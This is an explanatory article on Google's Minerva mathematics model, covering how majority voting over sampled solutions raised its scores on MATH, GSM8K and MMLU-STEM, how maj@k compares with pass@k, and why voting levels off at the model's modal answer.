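# Minerva's majority-voting results on MATH, GSM8K and MMLU-STEM

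## Minerva, its benchmarks and the scoring of repeated samples

Minerva is a language model for mathematics and science that Google Research announced in June 2022. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, and it writes by picking tokens one after another. Given a question, Minerva writes out a worked solution and ends with a final answer, without using a calculator or any other program. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) reported in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* that it beat the best earlier results on several benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with known answers. The improvement came partly from the training data and partly from letting the model attempt each question many times and submitting the most common final answer. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the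 largest model scored 33.6% with one attempt per question and 50.3% with a vote among 64 attempts.

Both scores come from the same trained model. They differ in how many solutions the model generated, how random the sampling was, and the rule for reducing the solutions to a single answer.

### The models

The Minerva team took three sizes of PaLM, an existing general-purpose Google model, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and continued training each one on mostly technical text. Scientific papers from the arXiv preprint server and web pages containing mathematics each made up 47.5% of the mixture. The other 5% was ordinary text of the kind PaLM had already been trained on. The technical part came to 38.5 billion tokens, or 118 gigabytes according to Google's announcement, *Minerva* (Dyer and Gur-Ari, 2022).

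Standard cleaning of web text often strips out the symbols and formatting that carry a formula's meaning. The team wrote their own cleaning steps so that the model trained on intact equations. They discarded the formulas in roughly a fifth of the web documents, because most of those formulas were in a format their extraction did not cover. They also filtered about 2 million arXiv papers down to 1.2 million.

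The 8B model received this extra training on 164 billion tokens, the 62B model on 109 billion and the 540B model on only 26 billion. Given the data mixture, training covered the technical text about four times for the 8B model but less than once for the 540B model. Lewkowycz and colleagues call the 540B model "highly undertrained" compared with the other two. Its training still used far more computation, because a bigger model needs more computation per token. It took 29 days, while the 8B model took 14 days on hardware an eighth the size. Any comparison across the three sizes therefore mixes the effects of model size and the amount of extra training.

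### The benchmarks

MATH is the hardest of the three benchmarks. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from high school competitions, covering seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. They set aside 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The models they tried scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. The researchers also gave a few university students an hour to solve 20 of the problems without a calculator. One who did not like mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

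GSM8K is much easier. Its 8,500 grade-school word problems, about 1,000 of them for testing, each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues wrote in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) that a bright middle school student should be able to solve all of them.

MMLU-STEM covers 18 of the 57 subjects in the general knowledge test that *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced. These are science, mathematics and engineering subjects, from abstract algebra to machine learning. Each question is multiple choice with four options.

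### From question to score

For every MATH question, Minerva received the same "4-shot" prompt, which showed it the format through four training-set problems with worked solutions, without any further training. The team chose the four from a random eight, leaving out any with plotting code, and used only four so that most questions would fit within 1,024 tokens. When the text was too long, they cut it from the left, starting with the earliest example. Each worked solution ended with "The final answer is [answer]. I hope it is correct." The model tended to copy this wording, which made its answers easy to find. It could write up to 512 tokens per solution. For GSM8K, the team used a different prompt of step-by-step solutions, taken from earlier work.

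For a single attempt, the team used greedy decoding, in which the model takes its most probable next token at each step. This produces the same solution to a question every time, which is useless for voting, so for repeated attempts they drew tokens at random. They set the sampling temperature $T$ to 0.6. The program divides the model's raw score for each token by $T$ before turning scores into probabilities, so a temperature below 1 favours the likelier tokens. At 0.6, a token that was twice as probable as another becomes about 3.2 times as probable. They also used nucleus sampling at 0.95, which excludes unlikely tokens by drawing only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%.

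The 62B model scored 26.5% on MATH with greedy decoding but only 21.8% with one random sample at temperature 0.6, both under strict string matching. Majority voting over such samples therefore has to make up 4.7 points before it improves on greedy decoding.

The number of samples varied with the model and the benchmark:

| Model | Extra training (tokens) | Samples per question, MATH | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM |
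|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva 8B | 164 billion | 256 | 100 | 16 |
| Minerva 62B | 109 billion | 256 | 100 | 16 |
| Minerva 540B | 26 billion | 64 | 40 | 16 |

A program grades each solution by finding the stock sentence and extracting the answer from it. It then normalises the answer by keeping only what follows the last equals sign, removing units and words such as "dollars" or "mph", stripping boxes and bold type, and turning 100,000 into 100000. Finally, it passes the model's answer and the correct one to SymPy, a software library for algebra, which subtracts one from the other and checks whether the result simplifies to zero, so $1/\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{3}/3$ count as the same answer. If SymPy takes longer than five seconds, the answers count as different. The SymPy step added only about one percentage point to MATH scores.

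Samples are scored only on their final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning, called a false positive, gets full credit.

With repeated samples there is one more step, the vote. The program groups the solutions by final answer and submits the answer with the largest group. In symbols, if $a_1, \dots, a_k$ are the final answers of $k$ samples, the submitted answer is

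$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if sample $i$ gave answer $a$ and 0 otherwise.

MMLU-STEM departs from this scheme. For the single-answer score, the team gave the model five example questions from the subject and took the option it rated most probable, without having it write a solution. For the vote, they switched to a prompt with written reasoning and drew 16 solutions. The gap between the two scores therefore reflects the reasoning as well as the voting, and readers cannot separate the two effects from the headline numbers alone.

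### Three ways to score the same samples

Maj@k is the share of questions that the majority vote gets right with $k$ samples per question. Lewkowycz and colleagues write it maj1@k because they also report maj5@k, the share of questions for which the correct answer is among the five most common. Pass@k, which later papers also call coverage, is the share for which at least one of the $k$ samples is correct. On any given set of samples, maj@k can be no higher than maj5@k, and maj5@k no higher than pass@k.

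As an invented example, suppose a model is asked ten times how many positive divisors 60 has. The correct answer is 12. Three samples answer 10, an easy mistake that comes from leaving out 1 and 60. Two answer 12, and the other five answer 6, 8, 11, 14 and 16. One correct solution ends with "3 · 2 · 2 = 12" and the other with "12", but normalisation groups them together.

- maj@10: the vote submits 10, which is wrong. The question scores 0.
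- maj5@10: 12 is the second most common answer, so it is in the top five however the ties below it fall. The question scores 1.
- pass@10: at least one sample is correct. The question scores 1.

If one of the three 10s had been 12 instead, 12 would have won the vote three to two, and the other two measures would not have changed.

The same ten samples can also give an estimate of pass@k for smaller $k$. The obvious method is to draw $k$ samples and see whether any is right, but each question then contributes a bare 0 or 1 and the estimate is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, generate a larger number $n$ of samples, count the correct ones, $c$, and compute

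$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

for each question, then average over all questions. Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ samples out of $n$, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ samples that are all wrong. The fraction is therefore the share of possible draws that would have failed. In the divisor example $n = 10$ and $c = 2$. For $k = 1$ the formula gives 0.2, as it should. For $k = 5$ it gives $1 - 56/252$, or about 0.78. For $k = 10$ no all-wrong draw exists, and the result is 1.

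A tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate, 2 in 10, and compute $1 - (1 - 0.2)^5$, which gives 0.67. Chen and colleagues show that this is biased (on average it comes out too low), while their formula is not. If each sample is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the true value of pass@k is $1 - (1-p)^k$. The count $c$ then follows a binomial distribution, and the expected value of the fraction in their formula is

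$$\sum_{c=0}^{n-k} \binom{n}{c} p^c (1-p)^{n-c}\, \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} = (1-p)^k \sum_{c=0}^{n-k} \binom{n-k}{c} p^c (1-p)^{n-k-c} = (1-p)^k.$$

The last sum equals 1 because it adds up all the probabilities of a binomial distribution with $n-k$ trials. *CodeForge-MA*, a paper on code generation from October 2026, still uses the formula unchanged.

The deeper difference between the measures is that voting chooses its answer by counting and needs the answer key only to grade the result, so anyone with enough computing power can use it on a new question. Pass@k requires somebody to recognise the correct sample among the $k$, and Chen and colleagues describe the measure as the work of an oracle that already knows the tests. A programmer may have tests to run, but there is usually no equivalent for a competition problem with an unknown answer. Pass@k is therefore an upper bound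 on what any method of choosing among the same samples could achieve, and maj@k is what one very simple method does achieve.

### Where the method came from

The Minerva team, writing in June 2022, took majority voting from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), a Google paper from that March, and did not present it as new. The method, which the paper calls "self-consistency", samples many lines of reasoning and keeps the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. It needs no extra training or human labels. Wang and colleagues had already tried it with 40 samples per question on the 540B version of PaLM, the model from which the largest Minerva was built. They also tested giving likelier solutions heavier votes, but on GSM8K the plain count did just as well, scoring 74.4% against 74.1% for the weighted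 vote.

Cobbe and colleagues had earlier used a related method. They trained a second model, a verifier, to rate solutions, and in one experiment took a vote among only the top-rated ones. They also reported pass@k, which they called test@N. Chen and colleagues credit pass@k to a 2019 paper by Kulal and others.

Minerva's maj1@k notation comes from *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), which measured a program-writing system by n@k, the share of problems it solves when it may generate $k$ programs but submit only $n$. In maj1@k, Minerva submits one answer, chosen by majority vote among $k$ samples.

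### Limits the authors state

In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Lewkowycz and colleagues name the computation required as one limit of voting. Drawing 256 samples for each of the 5,000 MATH test questions means generating 1.28 million solutions, compared with 5,000 for greedy decoding. This is presumably why the 540B model got only 64 samples per question. The researchers also ran each experiment once and gave no error bars, which they describe as standard for models this expensive. They kept the code and models proprietary, so outsiders could not rerun the tests.

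Voting is also limited to problems with a well-defined final answer to count. Two correct proofs of the same theorem can have hardly a line in common, so the method is poorly suited to theorem proving and open-ended scientific questions. Wang and colleagues had noted the same restriction, and thought voting might extend to free text given some way to tell whether two outputs agree. Li and colleagues had already found a way to do this for computer programs. They ran the candidate programs on the same made-up inputs, grouped those that produced the same outputs, and submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group.

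## How much voting raised the scores at each model size

Voting raised the score of every Minerva model on every benchmark in the paper's main results. The table below gives the scores Lewkowycz and colleagues reported for one answer per question and for a vote among $k$ samples. The last three columns are calculated from those scores and show each gain in three different ways.

| Benchmark | Model | $k$ | Single answer | maj@k | Gain in points | Ratio | Gain in log-odds |
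|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8B | 256 | 14.1% | 25.4% | 11.3 | 1.80 | 0.73 |
| MATH | 62B | 256 | 27.6% | 43.4% | 15.8 | 1.57 | 0.70 |
| MATH | 540B | 64 | 33.6% | 50.3% | 16.7 | 1.50 | 0.69 |
| GSM8K | 8B | 100 | 16.2% | 28.4% | 12.2 | 1.75 | 0.72 |
| GSM8K | 62B | 100 | 52.4% | 68.5% | 16.1 | 1.31 | 0.68 |
| GSM8K | 540B | 40 | 58.8% | 78.5% | 19.7 | 1.34 | 0.94 |
| MMLU-STEM | 8B | 16 | 35.6% | 43.4% | 7.8 | 1.22 | 0.33 |
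| MMLU-STEM | 62B | 16 | 53.9% | 63.5% | 9.6 | 1.18 | 0.40 |
| MMLU-STEM | 540B | 16 | 63.9% | 75.0% | 11.1 | 1.17 | 0.53 |

The 540B model's majority vote used fewer than 256 samples per question, which is easy to miss in later papers. *Llemma* (Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), which presents two open mathematics models built on a similar plan, reprints Minerva's scores. Its caption gives $k$ as 256 for MATH and 100 for GSM8K, with no exception for the 540B model. The smaller $k$ probably lowered the 540B model's scores only slightly. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that 64 samples reach 97% of the accuracy of a very large vote on MATH. If that held for the 540B model, 256 samples would have raised its MATH score to about 52%.

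The 62B model's majority-voting score on GSM8K is 68.5% in the main table but 67.5% in an appendix, both for 100 samples, and the researchers do not explain the difference. The lower figure would reduce the gain to 15.1 points.

On MATH, extra training on technical text raised the 540B model's score more than voting did. PaLM 540B scored 8.8% before that training, which added 24.8 points, and voting added another 16.7. On GSM8K, voting helped more. PaLM 540B already scored 56.5%, the training added only 2.3 points, and voting added 19.7.

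### Whether larger models gain more

On MATH, majority voting helped larger models more in percentage points but less in relative terms. The gain rose with model size from 11.3 to 16.7 points, while the ratio of the score with voting to the score without it fell from 1.80 to 1.50.

The gain in points and the factor of improvement both depend heavily on a model's starting score. A model that starts at 58.8% can gain at most 41.2 points, which is a factor of 1.7. In experiments by Wang and colleagues on MultiArith, an easy arithmetic benchmark, voting added 23.9 points to the score of LaMDA 137B but only 4.6 points to that of PaLM 540B, which was already at 94.7%.

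Log-odds are less sensitive to the starting point. The odds of a correct answer are $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. For the 540B model on MATH, the odds were $0.336/0.664 = 0.506$ with a single answer and $0.503/0.497 = 1.012$ with the vote. The gain is

$$\ln 1.012 - \ln 0.506 = 0.012 - (-0.681) = 0.693,$$

which is almost exactly $\ln 2$. In other words, voting doubled the odds. It multiplied them by 2.01 for the 62B model and by 2.07 for the 8B model. With 5,000 test questions, chance alone could shift each of these log-odds gains by about 0.05, so the slight decline from 0.73 to 0.69 means nothing.

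A constant doubling of the odds is enough to explain why the gain in points grew. A model that starts at accuracy $p$ and doubles its odds ends at $2p/(1+p)$, so it gains

$$\frac{2p}{1+p} - p = \frac{p(1-p)}{1+p}.$$

This comes to 10.6 points for a model that starts at 14.1%, 15.7 for one at 27.6% and 16.7 for one at 33.6%, all close to what the three models actually gained. The formula gives its largest gain, about 17 points, at a starting accuracy of 41%, and smaller gains above that. By this explanation, the larger models gained more points on MATH because they started nearer the middle of the scale.

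GSM8K fits this pattern less well. Its log-odds gains, from the smallest model to the largest, are 0.72, 0.68 and 0.94, so the largest model gained the most even on this measure. Each figure is uncertain by up to 0.09 because the test set has only about 1,300 questions, but the jump to 0.94 is probably too big to be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues had seen something similar. They wrote that the benefit of voting, measured in points over greedy decoding, grows with scale. On GSM8K, with 40 samples per model, voting added 3.2 points for the 20B model UL2, 10.6 for LaMDA and 17.9 for PaLM 540B. In log-odds those gains are 0.61, 0.62 and 0.81, again flat at first and higher for the largest model.

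Their results also include a better test of whether model size drives the gain from voting. They ran two versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, and list both at 175 billion parameters. On GSM8K, voting raised the weaker version from 14.6% to 23.4% and the stronger from 60.1% to 78.0%, gains of 8.8 and 17.9 points (0.58 and 0.86 in log-odds). So at least part of the apparent effect of size comes from how good the model already is.

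The 540B model had fewer samples on MATH and GSM8K, so comparisons with equal $k$ are a useful check. The Minerva team also collected 272 undergraduate science problems from MIT's OpenCourseWare and drew 64 samples per problem at all three sizes. Voting raised the scores from 7.7% to 12.5% at 8B, from 12.9% to 23.5% at 62B and from 17.6% to 30.8% at 540B, which is 0.54, 0.73 and 0.73 in log-odds. The 8B model gained less, but its gain amounts to only 13 problems. Azerbayev and colleagues used 256 samples on MATH for both of their Llemma models. The 7B model went from 18.0% to 33.5% and the 34B model from 25.0% to 43.1%, which is 0.83 and 0.82 in log-odds. As with Minerva on MATH, the log-odds gain is similar across model sizes, though the odds multiplier is a little higher for Llemma.

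These results are too limited to establish a general rule about model size. Minerva has only three sizes, and the largest had much less of the extra training than the others. Llemma has only two, and the larger one also had less extra training. Neither set of results covers very small models. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*. They found that an ideal rule for deciding when to vote would give accuracy at least 9% higher, in relative terms, than voting on every question.

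### Two faults in the baseline

It is tempting to read the single-answer column as maj@1, the left end of a curve that climbs to maj@256. On MATH and GSM8K it is not, because those answers are greedy, while maj@1 would be the lower score of one random sample. The team published the relevant scores only for the 62B model on MATH, without the SymPy step:

| 62B on MATH, without SymPy | Score |
|---|---|
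| One sample at temperature 0.6 | 21.8% |
| One greedy answer | 26.5% |
| Majority vote | 42.0% |

Voting raises the score by 15.5 points over a greedy answer and by 20.2 points over a single sample. Elsewhere, the paper gives the same vote's score as 42.2%, another small discrepancy. The 15.5-point gain is the better figure for deciding whether voting is worth the extra computation, since greedy decoding generates only one answer, while the 20.2-point gain is better for studying what happens as $k$ increases.

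The choice of baseline also affects the comparison across sizes. The 62B model's log-odds gain is 0.95 when measured from a single sample, instead of 0.70 from the greedy answer. Nobody outside Google knows the single-sample figures for the 8B and 540B models, so the doubling of the odds at every size may hold only against greedy answers.

Minerva scored 4.7 points higher with greedy decoding than with sampling, which is an unusually wide gap. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) also reports that greedy decoding beats sampling on most benchmarks. But *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) compared greedy scores with the average of 50 samples for four newer open models on four benchmarks, and none of the sixteen gaps reached 4.7 points. On GSM8K, greedy decoding led by at most 1.2 points. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, sampling did better for all four models.

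The same Minerva experiment shows that the benefit of drawing many samples depends on how the final answer is chosen. Choosing the solution to which the model assigned the highest probability, instead of the most common answer, gave a score of 23.8%, lower than that of a single greedy answer.

The MMLU-STEM gains of 7.8, 9.6 and 11.1 points combine the effect of voting with the effect of writing out the reasoning. For the single-answer score, the model rates the four options without writing a solution, while the vote counts answers from 16 written solutions. The paper doesn't report a score for one written solution per question, so readers can't separate the two effects.

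Llemma's results give some idea of how much voting alone can raise scores on this benchmark, because Azerbayev and colleagues used written reasoning both with and without voting. Voting among 16 samples raised their 7B model's score from 37.7% to 49.9% and their 34B model's from 49.0% to 59.7%, gains of 12.2 and 10.7 points. If voting raised Minerva's scores as much, the switch to written reasoning added nothing and may even have lowered the 8B model's score by a few points. That is possible, since Wang and colleagues point out that written reasoning can lower scores on some language tasks, and that voting still helps there. But this is a guess, because Llemma is a different model.

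### More samples or a larger model

Majority voting takes more computation per answer. An alternative is to ask a larger model once. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) puts the main computation at two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. For solutions of similar length, parameters times samples is therefore a rough measure of the computation per answer.

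By that measure, the 8B model with 256 samples uses about 35 times as much compute as one answer from the 62B model ($8.63 \times 256 / 62.5$), yet it scores lower on MATH, 25.4% against 27.6%. The 62B model with 256 samples uses about 30 times as much compute as one answer from the 540B model, but it scores higher, 43.4% against 33.6%. The pattern is the same on GSM8K with 100 samples. The 8B model with voting scores 28.4%, against 52.4% for a single 62B answer, and the 62B model with voting scores 68.5%, against 58.8% for a single 540B answer.

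Going from 8B to 62B raised the log-odds on MATH by 0.84, while going from 62B to 540B raised them by only 0.28. Voting raised them by about 0.7, enough to make up for the second step in size but not the first. The gain from the second step might well have been bigger if the 540B model had received as much extra training as the 62B model, so that comparison makes voting look better than it otherwise might.

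Neither comparison uses equal compute. About seven samples from the 8B model take as much compute as one 62B answer, and about nine from the 62B model take as much as one 540B answer. The main results have no scores for so few samples. They show that a smaller model with voting can overtake a larger one by using much more compute, but not whether it can ever reach a given score with less. Someone already willing to use the compute for voting could also move up a model size. Voting with 64 samples from the 540B model takes about 2.2 times as much compute as voting with 256 from the 62B model, and scores 6.9 points higher.

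The estimate leaves out training, which took far more computing for the 540B model. It also leaves out the prompt. A program can process the prompt once and reuse the result for all 256 samples, so the prompt adds a much smaller share to the computing time for voting than to that for a single answer. Pope and colleagues measured inference on PaLM models of the same three sizes and found that, in large batches, processing a prompt token takes about half as much computing time as generating a token. With a full prompt of 1,024 tokens and a full solution of 512, including the prompt would lower the two ratios from 35 and 30 to about 18 and 15. The ratios would fall less on a benchmark, because every question shares the same worked examples and a program could reuse the results for those too.

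Batch size also affects how much chip time a vote takes. Pope and colleagues found that chip time per token is proportional to parameters only when the chips work on more than about 512 sequences at once. In smaller batches, the chips spend much of their time loading the model's parameters from memory, so each token takes longer. A benchmark run has enough questions to fill a batch. When one user asks one question, drawing 256 samples uses capacity that a single answer would waste, so the vote takes much less than 256 times the chip time of one answer.

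A 62B vote might finish sooner than a single 540B answer, even though it costs more. With enough chips, all the samples can run in parallel, and Pope and colleagues estimate that the shortest achievable time per token grows roughly with the square root of model size. The 62B model could therefore write about three times as fast as the 540B model.

*Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier studies overrated small models with many samples because they counted arithmetic but left out memory traffic. For each new token, a model rereads stored data about all the earlier ones, and this store does not shrink in proportion to the model. In Qwen3, a family of open models, the store for a text of 32,000 tokens takes 3.5 gigabytes in the 0.6B version and only 8 in the 32B version. The effect is strongest for solutions of more than about 4,000 tokens. Minerva's solutions stop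 at 512, and PaLM's design keeps the store unusually small, so counting memory traffic would probably make little difference here.

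## Why voting levels off while pass@k keeps rising

Most of the benefit of majority voting comes from the first few dozen samples. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that 16 samples per question on GSM8K and 64 on MATH are enough to reach 97% of the accuracy of voting over a very large number of samples. Pass@k was still rising at the largest $k$ they tried. They published these curves only for the 8B and 62B models.

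With 256 samples per MATH question, the 62B model scored 43.4% on maj@k, 64.9% on maj5@k and 84.5% on pass@k. Subtracting each score from the next shows where the correct answer ranked among the model's answers:

| Rank of the correct answer in 256 samples | Share of MATH questions |
|---|---|
| Most common | 43.4% |
| Second to fifth | 21.5% |
| Sixth or lower | 19.6% |
| Never appeared | 15.5% |

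So for about two fifths of the questions, the model produced the correct answer but majority voting selected a different one. In half of those cases, the correct answer was among the five most common. The 8B model has a similar gap, with 25.4% on maj@256 and 47.6% on maj5@256. On GSM8K with 100 samples, counting the five most common answers instead of only the top one raises the 62B model from 67.5% to 89.0% and the 8B model from 28.4% to 56.8%.

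### What a vote converges to

For any question, a model has some probability $p(a)$ of ending a sample with the answer $a$, regardless of the reasoning that leads to it. The modal answer is the one with the highest $p(a)$. As the number of samples $k$ grows, the share of samples giving each answer approaches $p(a)$, so the vote settles on the modal answer whether or not it is correct. Maj@k therefore levels off at the share of questions whose modal answer is correct.

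Pass@k needs only one correct sample, however rare. Its later gains come from questions that the model almost always gets wrong.

The most common answer is often correct because a question has many possible wrong answers and usually very few ways to write the right one, according to Lewkowycz and colleagues. In the NeurIPS version, they call the correct answer a "Schelling point", a game theory term for the choice people converge on without communicating. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that an answer given only 20% of the time still wins if the other 80% of samples all disagree with one another. But voting fails when many samples make the same mistake.

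Three invented questions show the different outcomes. In each, the remaining probability is spread across many other wrong answers, each with a very small share.

- **Question A:** the correct answer has probability 30% and the leading wrong answer 20%.
- **Question B:** the correct answer has 10% and the leading wrong answer 30%.
- **Question C:** the correct answer has 1% and the leading wrong answer 30%.

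| | Vote, $k=16$ | Vote, $k=64$ | Vote, $k=256$ | Pass@16 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71% | 87% | 99% | 99.7% | ~100% | ~100% |
| B | 9% | under 1% | under 1% | 81% | 99.9% | ~100% |
| C | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | 15% | 47% | 92% |
| Average | 27% | 29% | 33% | 65% | 82% | 97% |

A single sample answers question B correctly 10% of the time, but a vote among 64 samples almost never does. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) uses "backfire" for such cases, where a 64-sample vote has lower expected accuracy than a single sample. Between 16 and 64 samples, question A gains 16 points and question B loses about 9, so the average barely moves. Voting accuracy can therefore level off while some questions are still improving and others are getting worse.

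The same reasoning explains why more varied samples can raise pass@k but lower majority-vote accuracy. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) notes that pass@k benefits when a change in sampling makes a rare correct answer more likely. Majority voting benefits only if the change makes the correct answer the most common one, and it suffers if the correct answer was already the most common and no longer is.

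### How many samples it takes to find the modal answer

In an appendix, Lewkowycz and colleagues estimate how many samples it takes to tell the two most common answers apart. Let their true probabilities be $p_1$ and $p_2$. After $k$ samples, the observed share of an answer with probability $p$ has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{k}$, where $s = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Two standard errors either side give a range of roughly 95% confidence. The ranges for the two answers overlap as long as

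$$p_1 - \frac{2s_1}{\sqrt{k}} < p_2 + \frac{2s_2}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

Collecting the terms gives $\sqrt{k}\,(p_1 - p_2) < 2(s_1 + s_2)$, and squaring both sides gives

$$k < \frac{4(s_1+s_2)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The paper's printed formula omits the square on $s_1 + s_2$. This doesn't affect the paper's conclusion, because the next step assumes both probabilities are close to 0.5, where $s_1 + s_2 = 1$ and squaring changes nothing. The bound is then $4/(p_1-p_2)^2$, so $k = 64$ samples can resolve a gap no smaller than 0.25. The researchers call this "a very rough estimate". For other probabilities the square matters. Question A, for example, needs about 295 samples by the corrected formula and 343 by the printed one.

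Detecting a gap half as large in probability between the two most likely answers takes four times as many samples, so going from 64 to 256 samples only lowers the smallest detectable gap from 0.25 to 0.125. Few questions are likely to fall in that range, and the extra samples raise the score only on those where the most likely answer is correct. GSM8K probably levels off earlier because its questions are easier and the leading answer tends to win by more.

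However, the bound is stricter than a vote requires. It describes when an observer could be confident about which answer is modal, but a vote often picks the right answer well before that point. Question A has a gap of only 0.1, far smaller than 64 samples can resolve under the bound, yet a vote among 64 samples is right 87% of the time.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, prove a similar result for questions whose most likely answer is correct. If $\Delta$ is the gap in probability between the top two answers, then $2\ln(1/\delta)/\Delta^2$ samples are enough to keep the chance of a wrong vote below $\delta$. For a gap of 0.25 and a 5% chance of error, that is 96 samples. They also show that in the worst case voting needs on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ samples. With a scoring method that always ranks the correct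 answer first, $2\ln(1/\delta)/\Delta$ samples are enough, or 24 in the same example, because the correct answer has to appear only once.

### The modal ceiling and correlated samples

The Minerva team thought it likely that voting levels off because it settles on the modal answer, but did not prove it. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) later used the law of large numbers to prove that a vote converges to the model's most probable answer. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proved the same limit with Hoeffding's inequality, which also shows that the chance of any other answer winning shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows.

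Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call the limit the "modal ceiling". Let $c_q$ be the correct answer to question $q$ and $a_q^*$ the modal answer, and suppose that no other answer ties with it. Then

$$\lim_{k\to\infty} \text{maj@}k = \Pr_q\left[a_q^* = c_q\right],$$

where the probability is over questions drawn at random from the benchmark. The right-hand side does not contain $k$, so no number of samples can lift a vote above it. On a question where the modal answer is wrong but the correct one has some chance of appearing, the vote's accuracy falls to 0 and pass@k rises to 1.

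Across a benchmark, a model's samples of the same question are correlated because they share its difficulty, so they succeed or fail together. They therefore don't meet the independence condition of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about group decisions. Under the theorem, if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right. A model whose samples are right 60% of the time would then approach 100% by voting. But if the model always gets 60% of the questions right and always gets the other 40% wrong, voting leaves it at 60%.

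Bay and Yearick show that when voters are correlated and there are only two possible answers, the vote's accuracy converges to the share of questions that the model gets right more than half the time. With more than two answers the limit can be higher, since a correct answer can win with less than half the votes if the errors are scattered.

They also checked whether samples of a single question depend on one another after allowing for difficulty. Across five separate runs of a small Llama model on 500 MATH problems, the remaining correlation was about 0.0007. Repeated samples were therefore close to independent, and the plateau came from the model's preference for particular answers.

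Correlation due to difficulty limits something else, namely how precisely extra samples measure a model's average accuracy on a benchmark. If the correlation is $\rho$, then $k$ samples per question are worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, which never exceeds $1/\rho$. At $\rho = 0.5$, a typical value in the logs that Bay and Yearick analysed, even 10,000 samples per question are worth only about two. Testing on more questions would improve the estimate much faster.

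Differences in difficulty also explain why pass@k rises so slowly. One random sample from Minerva 62B is right on 21.8% of MATH questions. If every question had that chance of being answered correctly, pass@8 would be $1 - 0.782^8$, or 86%. The model needed 256 samples to reach 84.5% because it solves some questions nearly every time and others only once in hundreds of attempts.

Bay and Yearick show that if the success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, the unsolved share eventually shrinks in proportion to $k^{-\alpha}$. The constant $\alpha$ is small when there are many very hard questions. Fitting this to Minerva's 21.8% and 84.5% gives an $\alpha$ of about one third, so each halving of the unsolved share would take about eight times as many samples. Two data points are too few to test whether the formula fits, so this is only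 a rough guide. Pass@k might also stop short of 100%, because Minerva's nucleus sampling excludes the least likely tokens at every step, and a correct answer that depends on one of them can never appear.

### How many of the pass@256 solutions are sound

With 256 attempts at every question, pass@k is bound to count some false positives. The Minerva team checked solutions by hand to see how common they were.

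The Minerva paper first examined the 62B model's greedy answers to 20 MATH questions at each of the five difficulty levels. Among correct answers, the share with faulty reasoning was below 5% at levels 1 and 3, 10% at level 2, 15% at level 4 and 30% at level 5. This false-positive rate was 8% overall, weighted by how often the model answers correctly at each level.

They then turned to the questions that pass@256 counts as solved but the vote gets wrong, about 2,000 of the 5,000 in the test set. In 270 of these, exactly one of the 256 samples had the correct answer. The researchers read 25 of those lone correct samples:

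| Verdict | Solutions |
|---|---|
| False positive on a question that depends on a diagram | 2 |
| Clear false positive, with a wrong method | 4 |
| Right approach with a minor mistake | 4 |
| Correct, but with steps left unexplained | 4 |
| Correct | 11 |

In one clear false positive, the model was asked how many integers from 25 to 250 are not perfect cubes. Four of the 226 integers are cubes (27, 64, 125 and 216). The model instead cubed 25 and 250, took the logarithms of the results to be 4 and 7, and computed 7 − 4 + 1 = 4. It then subtracted 4 from 226 and got the correct answer, 222.

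Lewkowycz and colleagues put the false-positive rate in this group at roughly 30%. The first two categories make 24%, and adding the minor mistakes makes 40%, so their figure seems to count some of the minor mistakes and not others. They applied it to the 41% of questions that only pass@256 solves, and the 8% rate to the 43% that the vote also solves:

$$0.43 \times 0.92 + 0.41 \times 0.70 = 0.396 + 0.287 \approx 0.68.$$

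The main text therefore puts the true pass@256 above 68%. The appendix to the paper's first version gives 65% for the same calculation, apparently because of an arithmetic error. A rate of 40% would give 64%, and a rate of 24% would give 71%.

A sample of 25 gives only a rough estimate. If the observed false-positive rate is 30%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 50%, which puts the adjusted pass@256 between 60% and 74%. This adjusted figure is also likely to be too low, because the team checked cases where it expected the most false positives. Most of the 2,000 questions had at least two samples with the correct answer, and the model solved the question if the reasoning in any one of them is sound. Even 60% is well above the 43.4% from majority voting, so bad reasoning explains only part of the gap.

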